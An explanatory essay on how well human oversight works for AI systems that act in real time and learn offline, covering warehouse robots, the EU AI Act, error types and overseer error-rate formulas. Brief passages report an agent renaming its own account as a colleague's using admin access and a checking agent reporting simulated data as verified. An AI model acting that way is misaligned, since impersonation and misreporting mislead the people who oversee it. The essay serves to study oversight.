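# How well human oversight works in AI systems that act in real time and learn offline

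## How these systems act and learn, and what an overseer does

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means assigning people to watch an AI system and change what it does when it goes wrong. Operators supervised automatic equipment in aviation, nuclear power stations and factories long before machine learning. Systems that learn from their own operation complicate the job. Such a system acts in real time using a model that engineers trained earlier, and they use the record of its actions to train the next model.

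People can intervene in two loops. In the online loop, a deployed system observes its surroundings, chooses an action and carries it out in real time. In the offline loop, engineers use the logged experience to retrain the model, test the result and deploy it again. An overseer is a person whose job is to watch the system in either loop and who can change what it does. An error missed in the online loop usually affects one case, but one missed in the offline loop reaches every machine that runs the new model.

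### A warehouse robot and its two loops

Robin is a robotic arm in Amazon's warehouses. It lifts packages one at a time from a jumbled pile on a conveyor belt and sets each on a small wheeled robot, which carries it towards the right loading dock. *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) describes the fleet of Robin arms, which then handled up to 5 million packages a day.

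The online loop starts when the belt stops with a pile within reach. A camera above the cell takes a colour image and a depth image, and a neural network outlines the packages and labels their material. Software then generates candidate picks. Each pick specifies a point on a package, an angle for the tool and which of the tool's eight suction cups to switch on. For a scene *x* and a pick *p*, the software computes a list of numbers φ(*x*, *p*), such as the height of the package and how squarely the cups would meet its surface. A model uses these numbers to estimate *F*(φ(*x*, *p*)), the probability that the pick will succeed. The software ranks the candidates using this estimate, checks them in order for reach and collisions, and executes the first one that passes. The cycle then repeats on the changed pile.

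No step in this cycle waits for a person. If the arm drops a package or puts two on one carrier, it tries to fix the mistake and calls a human only if that fails (Wessling, 2022, *How Amazon trained its robot Robin to sort packages*).

The offline loop starts from the records of these attempts. Each record holds the images, the station, the type of arm and tool, and whether the pick succeeded. Engineers then choose which records to train on. Because failures are rare, Li and colleagues deliberately oversampled them. Failures made up about 15% of the roughly 395,000 picks in the main training set, compared with about 6% of the picks set aside for evaluation. The team used the main training set to train boosted decision trees, which combine many small trees of yes-or-no questions.

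The team first used stored records to measure how often a model ranked a random successful pick above a random failed one, where 0.5 is chance. On picks near the centre of a package, a model trained on older records scored 0.725, and one trained on recent records scored 0.755. Li and colleagues credit the fresher data, but the recent set was also much larger (395,000 picks against 230,000), so the comparison can't show which made the difference. The team then tested six ranking methods on working robots, giving each a small share of the fleet's traffic, about 1.16 million picks. The best hand-written rule failed on 7.7% of picks and the best learned ranking on 6.3%. A version with learned ranking went into production and picked more than 200 million packages, with a success rate of 98%.

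According to Wessling, Amazon retrained Robin every few days on new data from the fleet and hoped to issue updates several times a week. Improvements can spread quickly between sites. In Amazon Science's *Robotics at Amazon*, Sidd Srinivasa, then director of Amazon Robotics AI, recalled a picking robot that struggled with a new type of package. Once the model was fixed at that site, every other site received it, in some cases before the new package arrived there. *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* (2025) reports 20% fewer failures over 2 million picks in test cells that resemble Robin's.

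The two loops are linked because, as *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) notes, the deployed model determines both what the robot does and which situations appear in later training data. This affected Robin, whose older rules aimed for the centre of each package, so the logs held little about picks elsewhere. When Li and colleagues had robots pick at more varied points and swapped about 41,000 of those attempts into the training set, the score on off-centre picks rose from 0.802 to 0.848. Using newer data alone had not improved that score, since the model trained on older records scored 0.807. Resampling also could not correct for a sizeable share of failures that came from faults such as worn suction cups, which the model had no feature to represent. In training, these failures count against the pick even though the hardware was at fault.

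Learning systems differ in how often they update their models. *Robot-Powered Data Flywheels* (2025) formalizes a slow version, in which a robot begins deployment *t* with the model from the previous round, FM<sub>*t*−1</sub>, and collects raw data. A person or a program then reduces the data to a reliable subset, which is used to adapt the model for the next round. Faster systems update during deployment. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, discusses one of these, SOP, which streams a fleet's experience to a central learner. The interval matters because the pause between rounds is the natural time for an overseer to inspect a new model before it acts.

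### Where people stand in the two loops

A person can oversee these systems from six positions, which differ in when the person acts and what the action can change.

| Role | When the person acts | What the person can change |
|---|---|---|
| Approval gate | Online loop, before the action; the system must wait for consent | Whether this action happens |
| Live monitoring | Online loop, while the system acts | The action under way, by taking over or stopping the system |
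| Remote assistance | Online loop, when the system asks for advice | The information or advice the system works from; the machine keeps direct control |
| Later review of cases | After the action, from the record | The outcome, if it is still reversible, and what the organisation knows about its errors |
| Corrections for training | Offline loop, before retraining | The labels and examples from which the next model learns |
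| Release decision | Offline loop, after testing | Whether the new model replaces the old one |

Robin's designers left out the approval gate because of scale. At 5 million packages a day, a gate would require 5 million approvals, and a 98% success rate would still leave about 100,000 failed picks. Instead, when the vision model has low confidence in an image, the system sends it to human annotators and adds their outlines to the training data. Tye Brady, chief technologist for Amazon's robotics, told Amazon Science that a robot can also ask an employee for help perceiving or solving a problem and learn from the exchange. The employee's answer resolves the immediate case in the online loop and becomes a correction in the offline loop.

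Deciding whether to release a model update takes more than comparing pick statistics. Srinivasa gave the example of an update that leaves perception unaffected but changes how the robot brakes, so that its bearings wear out two months later. An engineer who compares only success rates before release would approve that update.

A person is commonly said to be "in the loop" when the AI's output needs their approval, and "on the loop" when they monitor the process and can step in. The legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg defined the phrases this way at a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues edited the proceedings, *Challenges of Human Oversight*. Neither phrase describes the annotator who draws outlines for the next training run or the engineer who signs off a release.

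### When oversight counts as effective

The Dagstuhl seminar also led to a general framework, which Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) set out in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene to mitigate its risks. "Deliberate" means an organisation has to name these people, train them and give them a place in its structure. Oversight is effective to the extent that it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm from the system's operation.

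This standard is demanding because it requires comparing what happens with an overseer to what would have happened without one. Counting reviewed cases or signed approvals cannot provide that comparison. The comparison also has to include the harm overseers do when they replace a correct output with a wrong one.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding forms of effectiveness. The first is handover, in which a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence, as when Robin calls for help. The person needs enough awareness of the situation to take over safely, but the machine has already signalled a problem. The second is error detection, in which there may be no such signal. A radiologist, for instance, may have to notice bleeding that the software missed on a head scan and decide whether to override the software's result. The third is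 synergy, in which the person corrects the wrong outputs and leaves the right ones alone, to the point where human and machine together do better than either would separately. Success at one form is weak evidence of success at the next. For example, a warehouse worker who promptly clears every dropped parcel may never notice a misrouted one that set off no alarm.

The framework also divides oversight into at least three layers, which can be illustrated with a hospital's scan-reading software. At the real-time layer, a radiologist corrects a faulty report on one patient before it does harm. At the systemic layer, developers or safety officers review results across many patients over days or weeks. They watch for drift, a gradual change in the system's behaviour or surroundings that makes its earlier testing less valid, and they can redesign or retrain the model. At the compliance layer, an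 officer enforces legal and contractual duties, for instance by ordering retraining in response to patient reports. Real-time oversight therefore happens within the online loop, systemic oversight happens mostly through the offline loop, and compliance oversight can affect both.

Oversight depends heavily on communication between the layers. A radiologist who overrides a bad output without reporting it protects that patient, but the software will make the same mistake on the next one. Gaube and colleagues therefore include a way to flag problems from the real-time layer to the systemic one, and they allow one person to hold roles in both.

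Each layer has its own cycle of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. Monitoring succeeds only if the relevant information reaches the overseers and they notice it and interpret it correctly. Intervention requires a person with the authority and skill to act, and an action that is feasible at that moment. The framework includes a template for documenting all this, which its developers filled in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The hiring example revealed a risk that two appointed overseers would each leave the job to the other. This supports using the template for planning, but the exercise did not measure any reduction in harm. Gaube and colleagues also accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible where many models or agents interact.

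### What the overseer needs

Markus Langer and Kevin Baum, who contributed to the framework, had already worked on the narrower question of what makes a person effective as an overseer. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions, all of which an effective overseer must meet.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. An overseer lacks it when the stop button is broken or when the organisation routinely disregards their objections, even though they appear to have a choice.

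An overseer also needs epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation to tell when to act and which action would help. A doctor with full authority to overrule a diagnostic program may still fail to notice that its diagnosis is wrong if they have little experience with the disease.

An overseer also needs self-control, the capacity to decide on a course of action and carry it through. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person who watches a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that anyone's mind would wander. Fatigue can have the same effect.

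The last condition is fitting intentions, meaning that the overseer wants to reduce the risks. A racist who oversees a university admissions system could use the override to push down applicants of colour whom the system had ranked highly. Milder conflicts also do damage, such as when a recruiter may have to guard against unfair rankings while also being responsible for hiring only the candidates who look strongest.

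On this account, the first three conditions also make someone morally responsible for an outcome, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. If a company appoints an overseer who cannot stop the system or cannot tell when it errs, the company therefore has no good grounds for blaming that person for an accident. Gaube and colleagues warn that overseers in this position carry responsibility without agency and become scapegoats.

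The conditions require "sufficient" power and knowledge without saying how much is sufficient. Sterz and colleagues leave the threshold open because, they argue, a factory robot and an admissions tool call for different amounts. As a result, a person may satisfy all four conditions on paper while harm continues at the same rate, and only the outcome test of the Dagstuhl framework would reveal this. The conditions are more useful for finding the fault afterwards. Sterz and colleagues note that the conditions also apply beyond live supervision. For example, the engineer who approves Srinivasa's update from pick statistics has the power to block it but lacks epistemic access to the wear on the bearings.

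Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself, can weaken three of the four conditions: the overseer's knowledge of the situation, self-control and commitment to the task. The bias is most likely when a system performs well, because overseers can then reasonably turn their attention to other work. If nothing bad happens for a while, this habit becomes what the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey called "learned carelessness". Overseers may therefore check the system less carefully in the online loop after retraining in the offline loop has improved it.

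### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law names this bias. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, in the current version on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. High-risk systems include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context.

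The provider, meaning the developer, must supply the system in a form that enables overseers to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the Act calls automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
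- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt, with a stop button or a similar procedure.

For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum. A separate provision, Article 26, requires the organisation that uses the system (the deployer) to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

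Most of the list corresponds to causal power and epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues find it uneven because it specifies a concrete stop button but only a loose duty to enable understanding. They also observe that automation bias is the only one of many psychological biases it names. The article requires only that the overseer be able to stay aware of this bias, not that anyone measure whether awareness improves the checking. Lauber-Rönsberg pointed out at Dagstuhl that the Act's notion of oversight covers only part of what people can do, because it concerns the period of use and the power to intervene in operation. Much of the offline loop falls outside that notion.

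These duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reported. For high-risk AI inside products already covered by EU safety legislation, such as medical devices and machinery, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. EN 18229-1, the European standard meant to turn Article 14 into engineering practice, was still in development in February 2026, according to the German technology association VDE in *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026). Compliance with such a standard creates only a presumption of conformity, so in a dispute the courts will still have to decide whether the oversight was effective.

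## Listing the errors to catch and placing people where they can catch them

Article 14 tells overseers to look for anomalies but does not list them. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, argue that anomalies may include unfair outputs as well as malfunctions. Without a list of likely errors, people often try to check everything. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave workshop participants 20 minutes to oversee software that had graded 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often went through the tests one by one and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the kinds of answers the software graded badly or to recheck borderline grades. The workshops did not measure which approach caught more errors.

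### Eight kinds of error

Four kinds of error arise while a system is acting. The simplest is a single wrong action. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a software agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and instead of looking Turner up, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to someone else and waited 81 turns for a reply.

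A system can also encounter an unfamiliar situation. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (European Data Protection Supervisor, 2025) gives the example of a fatal crash in 2016. A Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck crossing the highway against a bright sky, a combination that was rare in its training data.

A small early mistake does damage when later steps depend on it. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses a run in which a coding agent tried at step 2 to move into a project's folder. The command failed without an error message, and the agent assumed it had worked. It then built an entire website in the wrong folder, and the first error message appeared at step 23.

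When the goal is misunderstood, the result can be useless even if every step is sound. In ten of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, a managing agent garbled the task or replaced it with a different one when passing it to its team, so the agents doing the work never received the real question.

Two further kinds of error become visible only across many cases, and the first is an unfair pattern. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of software that invites four of ten male applicants and three of ten female applicants to interview. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, which might breach a minimum set by the provider, but an overseer couldn't see this from any single rejection. With numbers this small, one more invitation to a woman would close the gap. An overseer would need about 350 applicants of each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting a real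 difference between rates of 30% and 40% at the usual 5% significance level.

The other is drift. Suppose customers of a warehouse like Robin's gradually order more goods in soft envelopes, and the arm's success rate falls by a tenth of a percentage point each month. Each failure would look like the ordinary failures before it.

The remaining two kinds of error start in the offline loop. Training data may be corrupted or mislabelled, as when a worn suction cup drops a package and the log records the drop as a bad choice of pick. An update may introduce a fault, such as the change in braking that wears out a robot's bearings two months later. Updates can cause faults in software agents too. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues found in *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) that newer models could break an agent's workflow, so teams had to keep older models running alongside them.

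### Four questions for each error

Four questions determine where a person could catch each of these errors:

- Can the person see the error in what the system shows them?
- Is there time to act before the harm occurs?
- Can anyone undo the action afterwards?
- Does the person know better than the system?

If an action can't be undone, the overseer must either approve it beforehand or be able to stop it in progress, but later review may be enough for actions that are easy to undo. When a single case doesn't reveal the error, the overseer needs totals across many cases. If the cause is in the training data or a new model, it is easiest to remove before release.

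People often miss errors in work they are supervising. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to supervise a coding agent on six Python tasks each. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a deliberately inserted error that the automatic checks did not detect. Although the instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions, participants fixed only 28 of the 71 inserted errors. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They readily identified faults when the checks failed visibly.

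Beginners fixed 17% of the seeded errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. These percentages are rough, since only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part. Experience with AI agents was not associated with fixing more errors, which is a reason to choose overseers for their knowledge of the work.

People need to approve fewer actions when most actions can be undone. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to classify 998,481 agent actions. About 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, requiring approval only for irreversible actions would interrupt someone about eight times per thousand actions. But Claude classified each action in isolation, and a reversible action can still do lasting harm if nobody notices it. Undoing an action also means reversing everything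 it changed. For example, restoring the agent's memory would not have restored the account it renamed.

The table answers the four questions for each of the eight errors. The answers are judgements about typical cases, and a particular system may need different answers.

| Error | Can a person see it? | Is there time? | Can anyone undo it? | Does the person know better? | Best position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
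| Single wrong action | Yes, if the screen shows the action and its target | Often only if the system waits | Depends on the action | Usually, within their own field | Approval gate if irreversible; otherwise later review |
| Unfamiliar situation | Yes, if they are watching or the system asks | Seconds, unless the machine can stop safely | Not after a collision | Often | Remote assistance if the machine can stop and ask; otherwise live monitoring |
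| Small early mistake | Rarely, without checking the agent's assumptions | Often only a step or two | Yes, until it has outside effects | Yes, if they know the setting | Approval gate after the first steps, then live monitoring |
| Misunderstood goal | Only beside the original request | Yes, before work starts | Yes, at the cost of the work | Yes, if they made the request | Approval gate on the plan |
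| Unfair pattern | Only in totals | Days or weeks | Partly, by reopening cases | With statistics and a clear standard | Later review of many cases |
| Drift | Only in trends | Usually days or weeks | Future cases only | With reliable records of outcomes | Later review of many cases |
| Corrupted or mislabelled data | In samples compared with the original events | Yes, before retraining | Yes, by correcting and retraining | If they know how the label arose | Corrections for training |
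| Fault from an update | Only if a test measures the affected part | Yes, before release | The model yes, its effects often not | With knowledge of the whole machine | Release decision, then later review |

No single position lets a person catch every error on the list, because the evidence of an error and the chance to prevent it often come at different times. A person at an approval gate can stop a payment, but sees one case at a time and so cannot see a hiring system's selection rate. A reviewer with a year's totals can see the rate, but by then the rejected applicants may have taken other jobs. An engineer can block a faulty update for the whole fleet, but only if someone has tested for the fault.

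The person also needs the power to act on what they see. In 2020 Ofqual, the UK exams regulator, used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted and disproportionately hurt disadvantaged students. According to the EDPS, Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group could not change how the algorithm was applied. Adding more overseers helps mainly when they examine different evidence, since two people who read the same summary are likely to miss the same error.

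### The time test

An overseer can prevent harm only if

*t*<sub>communication</sub> + *t*<sub>noticing</sub> + *t*<sub>deciding</sub> + *t*<sub>acting</sub> < *t*<sub>harm</sub>

Communication covers the time it takes to send information to the person and their command back to the machine. Noticing includes any time a case waits in a queue. The time to harm runs from the first sign of the error to the last moment when acting would still prevent the harm. The values below are assumptions to illustrate the calculation.

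| Case | Communication | Noticing | Deciding | Acting | Total | Time to harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely supervised car, 50 km/h | 0.2 s | 1 s | 1 s | 0.5 s | 2.7 s | 3.3 s | Passes |
| Remotely supervised car, 120 km/h | 0.2 s | 1 s | 1 s | 0.5 s | 2.7 s | 2.1 s | Fails |
| Instant bank transfer | 1 s | 30 s | 60 s | 5 s | 96 s | 10 s | Fails |
| Bank transfer held for an hour | 1 s | 30 s | 60 s | 5 s | 96 s | 1 h | Passes |
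| Prescription, same-day check | 1 min | 2 h | 5 min | 10 min | 2 h 16 min | 10 h | Passes |
| Prescription, weekly check | 1 min | up to 7 days | 5 min | 10 min | up to about 7 days | 10 h | Usually fails |

Suppose the car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) when an obstacle comes into view 60 metres ahead. If the brakes slow the car by 7 metres per second every second, it needs *v*²/2*a* = 13.8 metres to stop. It covers the other 46.2 metres in 3.3 seconds, and the overseer must act within that time. At 120 km/h, with the obstacle visible from 150 metres, the car needs 79 metres to stop and the overseer has 2.1 seconds. The margin is thin even at the lower speed, where an overseer who took two seconds to notice the obstacle would still act too late. Designers should therefore assume reaction times at the slow end of the human range.

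A car that can stop safely and request help gives a remote adviser minutes to respond. This works only if the car detects that it needs help and asks for it. The EDPS warns against assuming that it will, because a system may register high uncertainty and still have no mechanism for handing over to a person.

A live monitor cannot catch an instant transfer, but an approval gate can, because no money moves until the person agrees. The person must still be able to see the error. If a fraudster has changed the account number on an invoice, a screen that shows only the payee's name will not help. Stopping and rerunning a payment also risks paying twice. In a benchmark that Wang and colleagues cite, agents that simply retried after losing a confirmation message duplicated the action's external effect in 53% of trials.

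For the prescription, the ten hours end when the patient takes the first dose in the evening. That is the right deadline if the patient is allergic to the drug. If the dose is only slightly too high and would take a month to do harm, that leaves time for the weekly check.

When a software agent makes an error, the first visible sign can come too late for the run to be saved. Zhao and colleagues examined 1,184 failed runs by coding agents, using seven models released by 2025. In each run, human annotators marked the error that decided the outcome (median step 7), the point after which the agent never recovered (about step 12) and the first visible sign of trouble (about step 16). The median gap between the decisive error and the point of no recovery was one step, and 39% of runs had no gap. However, about a fifth of the runs remained recoverable for more than ten steps after the decisive error.

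An overseer who waits for an error message will therefore often step in after the agent has already gone wrong. Intervention can still help, because "unrecoverable" here means only that the agent did not recover by itself. A person could stop the run and start again, with little loss if the agent has changed nothing outside its workspace.

Zhao and colleagues also had a separate AI model read runs in progress and flag those already past recovery. It caught 18% of those runs when given only the task's name and 29% when also given the requirements. For failures in which the agent had ignored a requirement, the rate rose from 3% to 22%. A human overseer probably needs the requirements too, so the original request should appear beside the agent's work.

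### Where deployed agents place people now

Pan and colleagues studied agents in use between April and November 2025, through 20 interviews with development teams and a survey covering 86 systems in production or pilot use. Of the 60 systems with data on steps, 68% run at most ten before a person intervenes, and 47% run fewer than five. Of 31 systems, 74% rely mainly on human evaluation. Human evaluation here includes experts judging outputs during development, so the figure does not mean that people approve 74% of actions. Respondents probably came disproportionately from the researchers' professional networks.

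The interviews include examples of several of these positions. In one company, an agent recommends responses to technical incidents and engineers carry them out, which works as an approval gate. Another company's agent can write bug reports but cannot change the live system. Some teams have a second model score each output, then send experts the low-confidence cases and a random sample of the high-confidence ones. Without that sample, errors in high-confidence cases would never reach a person.

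Most of these systems leave time for human approval. Two-thirds of the surveyed systems can take minutes or longer to respond, and 15 of the 20 interviewed teams have agents that can work in the background. But evidence for later review can arrive slowly. Teams whose AI agents handle insurance may learn of an error only from a financial loss or a delay in a patient's approval.

Half of the decisive errors in the coding runs that Zhao and colleagues examined had occurred by step 7, so a ten-step limit would still have come too late for many of those runs. The runs are only loosely comparable to the interviewed teams' systems, because 16 of the 20 teams use predefined workflows, while the coding agents chose their own steps.

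As people gain experience, many move from approval gates to live monitoring. Anthropic found that new users of its coding agent let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that 69.2% of surveyed software practitioners reported interrupting, redirecting or stopping agents at work. None of these figures measures how many errors the interventions caught. Live monitoring also leaves little time to intervene on short tasks, since the median turn in Anthropic's data lasted about 45 seconds.

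### Where errors enter and which controls reach them

In November 2026, Wang and colleagues traced errors through 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents, mostly on question-answering tasks. In the median run, the error entered 18% of the way through. In 42% of runs, the error was a wrong decision made with adequate information, and in 26%, an agent had made something up.

In 68 of the 95 runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. One checking agent noted that some gyms' distances were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. The agents typically changed their next action but kept the false belief behind it.

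Wang and colleagues also assessed which controls would have addressed each error. An independent judge that read the unused evidence would have addressed 74% of errors, a written task contract fixed at the start 67%, and checking beliefs against the environment 43%. Human review would have addressed 33%, and it was not the most direct control in any run. Restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in 35 runs, but in 56 the agent would have repeated the error because the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule.

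The 33% figure is weak evidence about human ability because no people took part in the runs, an AI model did the annotation, and nobody reran the tasks with the controls in place. The results give more support to involving people earlier, so they can approve the task description and plan, and to sending them evidence that conflicts with the agent's beliefs. A person who received that evidence would do much the same job as the independent judge.

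In 37 of 88 runs in the study, the error entered before the step that human annotators had marked as decisive, usually because the plan or a list of facts already contained a false assumption. If people correcting those logs for retraining fixed only the marked step, the false assumption would remain in the training example.

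## Working out what a human check can achieve

A person well placed to catch errors can still make the results worse, because people sometimes override correct outputs. A short formula gives the balance between the errors an overseer removes and those they introduce.

### The error rate after review

Let *e* be the share of a system's outputs that are wrong. The overseer notices a share *d* of these errors (the detection rate), and each intervention fixes the error with probability *c*. The overseer also replaces a share *f* of the correct outputs with wrong ones (the false override rate).

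Some of the original errors survive because the overseer misses them or fails to fix them. Their share of all outputs is *e*(1 − *dc*). The outputs that the overseer spoils add another (1 − *e*)*f*. The error rate after review is therefore

*e*′ = *e*(1 − *dc*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Review lowers the error rate only if *edc* > (1 − *e*)*f*, which means that the overseer fixes more errors than they create.

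Suppose an overseer notices 40% of errors, fixes every error they notice and wrongly changes 3% of correct outputs (*d* = 0.4, *c* = 1, *f* = 0.03). The detection rate is close to the one Dissanayake and colleagues found among programmers. The table shows this overseer's results on 10,000 outputs from three systems.

| System's error rate | Errors before review | Errors fixed | Correct outputs spoiled | Errors after review | Error rate after review | Break-even *f* |
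|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 800 | 240 | 1,440 | 14.4% | 10% |
| 5% | 500 | 200 | 285 | 585 | 5.9% | 2.1% |
| 1% | 100 | 40 | 297 | 357 | 3.6% | 0.4% |

The same person improves the worst system's results but makes the two better systems' results worse. As a system improves, there are fewer errors to fix and more correct outputs to spoil. When the system's error rate is 20%, 77% of this overseer's changes are improvements, but when it is 1%, only 12% are. The overseer fixes as many outputs as they spoil when the error rate is 7%. To be useful on the 1% system without catching more errors, they would have to spoil fewer than about four in every thousand correct outputs.

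Detection (*d*) and correction (*c*) matter equally, because only their product appears in the formula. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates software that flags errors in SNAP, the US food-assistance programme, and staff who correct them. At baseline, each step succeeds 80% of the time, so 64% of the detectable errors are fixed. Cutting either rate to 60% lowers the share fixed to 48%, and in both cases 17 jurisdictions met their target for payment errors when reviewers relied on the software's flags alone. Detection depends mainly on the condition that Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, and correction on the one they call causal power.

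### When one mistake costs more than the other

Counting errors treats a missed fraud and a wrongly blocked payment as equally bad. Let *M* be the harm from an error that stays in place and *F* the harm from a false override. Review then reduces total harm if

*M*/*F* > (1 − *e*)*f* / (*edc*)

For the 1% system, the right-hand side is about 7.4. If a missed fraud does 20 times as much harm as a blocked payment, the 100 original errors cause 2,000 units of harm. After review, 60 missed frauds and 297 blocked payments cause 1,497 units. Review more than triples the number of errors but reduces harm by about a quarter. If a missed fraud is only five times as harmful, review raises harm from 500 units to 597.

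Checking also takes the overseer's time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports a test in which one of Anthropic's Claude models checked financial drafts that another AI had written. The instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. Checking every line took nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so a full check saved time overall only if more than 27/600 = 4.5% of drafts were wrong. The model caught 32% of the defective drafts with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. At those rates, a single lookup saves time once more than about 1.6% of drafts are wrong, so a partial check can be worthwhile at error rates too low to justify a full one. The test used 25 defective drafts for each number of lookups and involved no human reviewers.

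### Sensitivity and threshold

An overseer who intervenes more readily catches more errors but also spoils more correct outputs. Signal detection theory separates this readiness from skill at telling wrong outputs from correct ones. It models how suspicious each output looks to the overseer as a number. Correct outputs have an average of 0 and wrong ones have a higher average, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The overseer intervenes whenever the number exceeds a threshold.

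Sensitivity is the distance between the two averages. Its usual symbol is *d*′, which is a different quantity from the detection rate *d*:

*d*′ = Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*d*) − Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*f*)

Here Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. For the overseer above, *d*′ = −0.25 − (−1.88) = 1.63. Moving the threshold changes *d* and *f* together but leaves *d*′ unchanged.

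*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the rule for the best threshold. If correct decisions carry no extra reward, the overseer should intervene when the impression is at least

*β*\* = [(1 − *e*)/*e*] × (*F*/*M*)

times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a correct one. With equal costs and a 1% error rate, that ratio is 99. The next table gives the best result that an overseer with a sensitivity of 1.63 can achieve when both mistakes cost the same.

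| System's error rate | Errors caught | Correct outputs overridden | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 48% | 4.8% | 14.1% |
| 5% | 16% | 0.4% | 4.6% |
| 1% | 2% | 0.01% | 0.99% |

To minimise the number of mistakes with the 1% system, the overseer should almost never intervene, and review then achieves almost nothing. If a missed error is 20 times as harmful as a false override, the best threshold for intervening is lower, and the overseer should catch 43% of errors and override 3.6% of correct outputs. The original overseer did nearly this, which was a good way to minimise harm but a poor way to minimise the number of mistakes. Overseers therefore need to know how harmful each kind of mistake is before they start. To reduce both kinds at once, an organisation has to make overseers better at telling errors from correct outputs, for example by giving them better evidence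 or choosing people who know the work.

### Why people miss rare errors

The formula treats *d* and *f* as fixed, but both change with the error rate. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. They usually study it with visual searches, such as looking for a letter T among many Ls. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each comparison had one condition in which about half the images contained a target and another in which few did, most often 2–5%. In this literature, rarity alone can raise the miss rate from 10% to between 30% and 40%.

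The main cause was that people demanded more evidence before reporting a target when targets were rare. Their threshold rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, while their sensitivity barely changed. The increase was not reliably smaller for professional searchers than for novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger increases, so the true average may be lower than 1.8.

A higher threshold is the right response to rare errors if misses and false alarms are equally bad, but it does harm when a miss is much worse, as in cancer screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, measured the effect in a working clinic. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists, where about 1% of cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the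 same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. The false positive rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. The settings differed in more than prevalence, but the radiologists are unlikely to have taken less care over patients they believed were real.

By these figures, a better system still lets fewer errors through, even though reviewers miss a larger share of them. A 12% miss rate at 50% prevalence leaves missed cancers in 6% of all cases, while a 30% miss rate at 1% prevalence leaves them in 0.3%. The danger is in assuming that radiologists would still miss only 12% of cancers at the lower prevalence. That would predict missed cancers in 0.12% of cases, and the real figure would be two and a half times as high.

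Detection can fall much further for the rarest targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a search game with 78 illegal items, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted these 30 only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. An overseer may therefore be good at catching a system's common faults but bad at catching its rare ones, and an overall detection rate would not show the difference.

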